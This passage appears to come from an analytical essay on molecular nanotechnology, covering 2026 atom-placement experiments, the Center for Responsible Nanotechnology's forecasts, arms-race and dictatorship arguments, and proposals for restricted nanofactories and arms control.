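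In *What is a Nanofactory?*, the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose research network started by Freitas and Merkle, took this recommendation as support for its work. That is reasonable, but the committee's doubts were about the same quantities that Phoenix had to assume. The Royal Society's 2004 report was more dismissive and discussed the idea on only two pages. GiveWell noted that the report cited little more than the Smalley–Drexler exchange, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the chemist George Whitesides.

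The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally thought that some form of molecular manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted that engineers could follow Drexler's preferred route of using soft, biological-style machines to build hard, diamond-like ones.

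### What researchers could build by 2026

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company appears to have grown out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported placing carbon atoms on silicon two at a time. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. This team moved a flat silicon chip over upright molecules, each of which served as both a microscope tip and a tool. Every tool molecule carried two carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. A transfer had four steps:

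1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site.
2. Use a higher voltage to strip the iodine from a tool molecule.
3. Line up the carbon with the site and set the voltage to zero.
4. Move the chip closer in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre), pulling back to check each time, until the carbon stays on the chip.

The team then moved to a fresh molecule for the next transfer. They drew an X from nine carbon pairs and extended two-atom units into four-atom chains. Each type of transfer succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time.

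The following month, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, described similar work on bare silicon. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. This is close to the stickiness that Smalley predicted, but the team could control it. When they replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Cowie and colleagues had achieved the opposite result by preparing the surface differently. These experiments are good evidence that Smalley's objection doesn't rule out this kind of chemistry in general, though they cover only a few reactions.

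These experiments are still very far from a fabricator. Phoenix's blocks contain up to 1.4 billion atoms, about 80 million times as many as the X. Even at a 97% success rate, a sequence of 100 transfers would finish without an error only about 5% of the time. Researchers can inspect and sometimes correct their work, but Phoenix's fabricator would have to work without checking its results. The carbon experiments also took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, while Phoenix's factory would run at the freezing point of water. They required a full-sized microscope and used up a tool molecule with each transfer.

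Other groups have arranged far more atoms in other ways. Haikelson (2026), in *Scientists Come Closer to Arranging Atoms at Will*, reported that an MIT team had positioned about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal according to a plan. But rearranging atoms in an existing crystal is different from building a machine part.

Governments are also growing more interested, mainly because they want better chips and quantum devices. At a Chinese scientific conference described in Liu's *Xiangshan Science Conference* (2026), the physicist Gao Hongjun said that the United States, Japan and Australia had put atomic manufacturing into major development plans. Chen Hui of Hefei National Laboratory said that microscope-based methods were precise but still inefficient and hard to repeat reliably, and he recommended automation and AI control. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have already built an AI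 system that manipulates individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

In 2005 Phoenix set out three milestones: precise assembly under digital control, tools that can build more such tools, and factories that join their output into large products. He thought researchers had almost reached the first. By 2026 they had reached it in a basic form but had not reached the other two.

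### The forecasts and the record

CRN's forecasts were much more optimistic. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Phoenix saw "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades. The table compares that forecast with those in the 2008 chapter and the 2014 interview.

| Year | Forecast | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Within three decades, perhaps in as little as ten years | No nanofactory by 2013; the three decades end in 2033 |
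| 2008 | Plausible before 2020 if a programme of $100 million to $1 billion began around 2010 | No public sign of such a programme |
| 2008 | Relatively straightforward and inexpensive to develop well before 2030 | Nobody has built even a fabricator |
| 2014 | Perhaps as little as ten years from the start of a secret government programme | No public sign of such a programme |

The forecast for 2020 is hard to score because its condition was never met. In 2014 Phoenix estimated worldwide spending on molecular manufacturing at about $1 million a year, excluding any secret project. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.8 million a year in 2008–10. Lack of money may therefore explain much of the delay. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility and methods was holding the field back, while Jones thought progress was slow mainly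 because the science was hard. The 2026 experiments give Jones's view some support, since a team with more than 40 authors was still working on sequences of a few transfers.

In their other 2008 forecast, Phoenix and Treder expected general advances in nanoscale technology and computer modelling to make development fairly easy well before 2030, even without a special programme. With little more than three years left, this looks wrong. Planning was also slow. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists a development proposal with the dates 2008 and 2025, and the Collaboration describes the 2025 publication as the first comprehensive account of a possible route to a nanofactory.

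By 2014 Phoenix had also changed his mind about the safest route and now preferred gradual, public work by hobbyists and academics. He thought this was less likely than a secret state project to give one country a dangerous lead. He thought that such a group, with a well-designed start, had a reasonable chance of making objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but he didn't expect it to produce a nanofactory soon.

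In its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy reported that Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other experts it interviewed expected it to take longer. All of them thought that dangerous capabilities were very unlikely to surprise a close observer unless there was a secret project.

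In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder wrote that if molecular manufacturing arrived only in 2040 or 2050, other technologies would already provide many of its strengths and its impact would be smaller. They didn't consider such a late arrival plausible. It now seems quite plausible, although progress could be much faster with AI-controlled laboratories than it has been over the past twenty years.

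## Arms races, dictatorship and proposals for control

The third route to disaster is through governments. A state with nanofactories could enlarge its arsenal about as fast as it could copy the factories, and its rivals would have to decide how to respond. Gubrud (1997) first made this argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a Foresight conference.

Gubrud thought nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, because no government could expect a meaningful victory in an all-out war. He argued that self-copying production would break the stalemate between roughly equal powers. Each generation of copying that a state missed would leave it at about a two-to-one disadvantage. If production capacity doubles every d days, a state that starts t days late is outnumbered by

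2^(t/d) to 1

Gubrud wrote about assemblers that might copy themselves in 15 minutes. At that rate, a side that started an hour late would be outnumbered 16 to 1. He thought that even an imbalance of a few to one might convince the stronger side that a surprise attack would succeed. CRN expected slower copying, so such a lead would take days or weeks to develop, but the pressure to start early would be similar.

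He also worried that, with no borders to keep forces apart in the oceans and in orbit, each side's small armed machines would mingle with the other's. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, while the victim's warnings could travel no faster than light. Larger arsenals would make this worse, because putting eight times as many machines in the same volume of sea halves the average distance between neighbours. Swarms of tiny sensors would also make it impossible to hide missile submarines, one of the main ways a nuclear state can be sure of retaliating.

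Gubrud thought that deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs might undermine nuclear deterrence, but that a threatened state could respond by building more warheads, perhaps millions of them with molecular manufacturing. He thought the resulting balance of terror might still be unstable. He also thought that advanced artificial intelligence could create much the same problem by automating military production, even if nobody built an assembler.

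### Bostrom's stronger version

Bostrom used Gubrud's argument to show that defences against replicators would not make nanotechnology safe. Two evenly matched states would still build weapons until a crisis turned into a war, which might end humanity. He added that foreseeing this arms race wouldn't necessarily prevent it, since people had foreseen the nuclear arms race and it still happened.

Bostrom restated Gubrud's argument in a stronger form. Gubrud called an arms race unstable if surging ahead could bring a significant advantage, and a crisis unstable if moving first could bring one. Bostrom wrote of "dominant incentives", which in game theory means that one choice is better whatever the other side does. The table shows this with made-up payoffs, listing state A's first. "Escalate" means building more weapons in an arms race, or attacking in a crisis.

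| | B holds back | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A escalates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by escalating and 3 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. A therefore escalates either way. B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 1, when each would have had 3 if both had held back.

The 4 is fairly believable for an arms race, because nanofactories would make weapons cheap and a lead would be valuable. In a crisis, though, it means that a government would rather win a surprise attack than stay at peace. Suppose it values such a victory at only 2. Striking first is still much better than being struck, so the crisis is still unstable in Gubrud's sense, but A would now prefer to wait if it were sure that B would wait. If A thinks B will attack with probability p, attacking is the better choice when

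2(1 − p) + p > 3(1 − p)

This is true when p is more than 50%. If victory is worth 2.9, a suspicion of just over 9% is enough.

With Bostrom's payoffs, reassurance alone would achieve nothing, because each side would attack even a rival it trusted. With the weaker payoffs, inspections and openness could keep the peace, and a widely believed prediction of war could help cause one.

### Why nuclear deterrence might not carry over

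In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder doubted that mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, would work with weapons built in nanofactories. They argued that the Cold War had two main players, whereas many nations could join a race based on cheap factories. Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and relatively easy to track, but someone could smuggle a "starter" nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum and use it to build larger ones. The balance of power could also shift quickly. Phoenix and Treder accepted that governments unsure of a rival's strength might be cautious, but thought they might also be tempted to strike before the rival grew stronger.

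They also expected trade to restrain war less. Treder's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) had described trade and mutual assured destruction as the two mechanisms that had prevented a third world war. A nation with nanofactories could make nearly everything it needed from local materials, so it would have less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers and customers. Nations might still trade designs, but designs are easy to copy, and accusations of theft could add to the tension.

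The argument about trade is probably the weaker half of the case. The European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and went to war anyway, so the loss of trade may remove less protection against war than Treder supposed. Self-sufficiency would also remove some reasons to fight, such as dependence on foreign oil. However, Gubrud expected new disputes over the seabed, Antarctica and space, which molecular manufacturing would make worth exploiting.

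Phoenix and Treder also thought that aggressors would lose less by going to war, because robots could replace soldiers and the victor could quickly rebuild what it had destroyed. They didn't think robots would make war less bloody, since remote-controlled weapons could bring the fighting to civilians.

### Would a short lead produce a dictator?

Phoenix and Treder saw a possible winner-take-all situation, in which the first nation or group to gain the upper hand would have every incentive to take molecular manufacturing away from everyone else. They thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive if the leader had prepared its designs in advance. If the resulting struggle didn't end in a terminal war, it could well produce a global dictator.

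Gubrud expected rough parity instead. Relevant research was under way in many countries, and he thought that developing the technology early would cost far more than developing it slightly later. Even a very expensive national effort might therefore gain a lead of only a few years. He also doubted that politicians would dare to attack a state with a large nuclear arsenal. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union, which is some evidence for his view.

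The value of a lead depends heavily on the doubling time. If factories doubled every three days, a three-month lead would allow 30 doublings, and the leader would run into limits on energy and materials while its rival was just starting. If the factories and everything they need doubled once a month, the same lead would give only an 8-to-1 advantage. "Smart" weapons also need software, which Phoenix and Treder expected to take most of the development effort, and a state can't speed that up much by copying its factories.

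They also argued that if everyone accepted the case for pre-emption, the first developer would know that it was first, "because otherwise they would have been pre-empted". That certainty would be temporary, so it would encourage an immediate attack.

This seems too quick. Suppose a new developer initially sees a 50% chance that some rival already has the technology, and a probability s that such a rival would have attacked by now. If no attack has come, the chance that there is such a rival falls to

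(1 − s)/(2 − s)

This is about 9% if s is 90%, and 33% if s is 50%. To be nearly certain, the developer must believe that a rival would almost certainly have attacked already. General acceptance of the argument isn't enough to justify that belief. The rival might have succeeded only a month earlier and still be building its weapons, or it might not have found the developer's laboratory. Any developer that hesitates for these reasons also makes the inference less reliable for the next one.

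The chapter's two main fears are also in some tension. If nanofactories are as easy to hide as a stick of gum, a would-be dictator will have great trouble finding them all. A hidden factory could also rebuild an arsenal after an attack, which would reduce the benefit of striking first. The dictator would need surveillance good enough to find hidden factories, and Phoenix and Treder expected molecular manufacturing to supply small, capable sensor networks.

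A world government could also arise after a more even war, through the gradual growth of international institutions, or from an arms-control regime. Phoenix and Treder saw dangers even in the peaceful versions. A regime might restrict access to space so tightly that nobody could settle there, or it might provoke a backlash among people who had lost any experience of defending themselves. They counted permanent subjugation as a terminal catastrophe even if it were "humane". This fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk, though his 2002 paper mentioned surveillance, mind control and superintelligence as means to a permanent world dictatorship, not nanotechnology.

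Phoenix and Treder wrote that the probability, before 2100, of war with nano-built weapons, domination by governments that have them, or both "appears to be high". They ranked these two risks far above the others in the chapter, which included sudden mass unemployment, crime, people or machines with radically enhanced intelligence, and environmental damage from planet-scale projects.

They gave no calculation. They reasoned that both outcomes seem to follow directly from the technology's military potential, but first someone would have to develop molecular manufacturing this century, it would have to give an aggressor a large advantage, and diplomacy would have to fail. If each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 34%. Their warning about needless pre-emption also applies here. The lower payoffs for victory show how it could happen between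 two governments that would both have preferred peace.

### The restricted nanofactory

CRN's main technical proposal was a nanofactory that makes only approved products. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, imagined a household machine about the size of a microwave oven. Its fabricators would be fixed in place, as in other nanofactories, and all instructions would pass through a single interface. Making something would go roughly like this:

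1. The user picks a design, and the factory requests permission from a central controller.
2. The controller sends the design from a central library with a cryptographic signature and any special conditions, such as a doctor's request or a payment.
3. The factory checks the signature. Without a valid one, it will not build the design.
4. The fabricators make small blocks, and the factory joins them into the product.
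5. The factory reports its status throughout. It permanently disables itself if someone disconnects it, and the authority can also shut it down remotely.

Inventors could still create new products, but they would build them from ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms wide, each containing around a billion atoms. A block could hold a tiny motor or a computer but would be too big to manipulate individual molecules. As long as no block contained machinery for doing chemistry, nobody could combine blocks into a new fabricator. Software could approve many simple products automatically, while people reviewed the riskier ones.

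Phoenix and Treder wanted restricted factories to be widely available. They argued that withholding them would create demand for a black market and for independent development, and that a second project would be much easier than the first. A restricted factory could even be allowed to copy itself, since the copy would have the same restrictions.

This last feature is also the plan's main technical weakness. A factory that can build another factory must be able to build fabricators, so every household machine has the dangerous capability and only the controls prevent its misuse. The large blocks limit what an inventor can design, but they don't stop someone who has bypassed the controls. Phoenix and Treder recognized that such a person could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies that the authority could not shut down. Small risks also add up, as they do with the holders of replicator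 technology. With a billion factories in use, even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of cracking each one would make a breach somewhere more likely than not.

They nevertheless thought the control structure could be "virtually unbreakable", citing the cryptography used in smart cards and digital cellular phones. They expected digital rights management to use the same techniques soon, but pirates have repeatedly defeated it, which weakens their case. A nanofactory that could report tampering and summon the police would be harder to attack than a film disc, but a single successful attack would do far more damage.

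States are harder to control than individuals. A household that can print cheap goods may have little reason to want an illegal factory, but a government that wants weapons will still want its own, and it would have good reason not to rely on factories that a foreign authority could switch off. The plan therefore works best if one responsible group develops the technology first and everyone else accepts its terms, but arms-race arguments suggest that an outcome like this is unlikely.

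The approving authority would also have extraordinary power. It would decide what people could make, know where each factory was, and be able to stop production anywhere, which is much the same system a dictator would want. CRN's founders saw part of this problem, and argued in a companion paper that security, commerce and easily copied information require such different approaches that one organization could hardly manage all three without ethical conflicts. In 2008 they suggested designing new institutions that could hold centralized global power without becoming oppressive, but admitted this had serious practical problems.

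### Open defence and targeted bans

Phoenix and Treder's 2008 chapter put more weight on the balance between attack and defence. If defence turns out to be fairly easy, many independent powers can coexist even if some are unreliable. If it is much harder than attack, there will be strong pressure to concentrate power.

To help defenders, they proposed a research organization that would develop defensive technology and give all its results away. Groups could then protect themselves without running secret military programmes, and the organization might attract scientists who would otherwise work on weapons. They thought complete openness could make it trustworthy, though they acknowledged this is unusual in military or commercial work. However, a detailed description of a defence may help an attacker find its weak points. The proposal also needs the support of most nations, including the ones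 most likely to think they could win a race.

In his 2006 essay for CRN's task force, Freitas again argued against a general ban, on the grounds that nobody can build such defences without developing the technology. He preferred that governments regulate molecular manufacturing as they do fireworks and explosives, with light rules for the safest kinds, strict licensing for others and bans on the most dangerous.

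He used an example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds to show how a ban can backfire. Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and German missiles later bombarded London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because almost 70 years separate the two events and the German missiles came from a state programme, which a law on private experiments would hardly have affected.

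Freitas's argument is more convincing for replicators and criminals than for rival states. Gubrud pointed out that even a large civil-defence shelter system would alarm a country's rivals, because the country might be preparing to survive a war it meant to start. Defensive nanofactories would look still more threatening, since they could also make weapons. Gubrud therefore relied more on agreements, including a treaty against weapons in space and agreements letting states monitor each other's territory. He argued that inspectors could detect preparations for a massive build-up even if they couldn't check every laboratory. He wanted these agreements in place before any confrontation began, and ultimately wanted a single international security system.

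### Later assessments

Participants at the July 2008 conference in Oxford gave their own estimates of disasters before 2100, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported as medians:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
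| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |

The respondents clearly shared CRN's view that weapons were a greater danger than accidents, and rated extinction from weapons ten times as likely. The exact figures deserve much less trust, because the survey was informal, its participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned that cognitive biases had probably affected the answers. The median estimate for extinction from nanotechnology weapons is also higher than the one for all wars combined. This suggests that people answered each question separately, though the two estimates could be consistent, since terrorists might use the weapons too.

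Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, were more optimistic. They noted that only about ten nations had ever built nuclear weapons and only two had waged an open-ended arms race. They expected most states to want cheap precision weapons, which might help the United States and Russia give up nuclear ones. They weighed this against the danger from rogue states and terrorists, and tentatively judged the military effects beneficial overall. They couldn't decide whether the effects on surveillance would be good or bad, since citizens could also use cheap sensors to watch their governments.

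Umbrello and Baum's nuclear comparison doesn't really answer Phoenix and Treder, who thought nuclear restraint depended partly on how difficult and visible the weapons were to make. Gubrud's analysis also contradicts theirs on disarmament, since it suggests that a country that feared precise, numerous weapons might keep its nuclear arsenal or enlarge it. Umbrello and Baum are more persuasive in arguing that an arms race isn't inevitable and that governance would largely determine the outcome. They thought the technology might well be beneficial across all sectors combined, mainly because of its environmental promise, but they drew no definite conclusion.

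Snodin (2021) returned to the danger of dictatorship in *Nanotechnology*, a short overview for the Global Challenges Foundation's annual report. He suggested that tiny surveillance drones could lock in an existing global totalitarian regime, a more modest claim than saying that nanofactories would create one. He was perhaps even more worried that individuals might be able to make highly destructive weapons. He thought all of this was probably decades away, if it ever happened, and advised arms-control institutions to keep enough scientific expertise to follow the field.

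A year later, Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, roughly estimated a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible at all, with a median arrival date of 2110 if it is. Those figures imply at most about a 35% chance that it arrives by 2100, and a still lower chance of a war or dictatorship based on it by then. That is hard to reconcile with the "high" probability in the 2008 chapter, though Snodin stressed that his guesses were unstable. He also thought new weapons might either increase existential risk or reduce it by replacing more dangerous ones.

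The evidence behind all these judgments remains thin. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), Shvydun, Bristot and Sato described a literature still dominated by older, speculative papers. In its 2015 review, *Atomically precise manufacturing*, now on the website of its successor, Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy was "highly uncertain" how to weigh the risks and benefits of faster progress. Snodin leaned against speeding the technology up, partly because doing so might be hard to reverse. He expected a long period of development with clear warning signs, which would give governments more time to negotiate than Phoenix and Treder feared.
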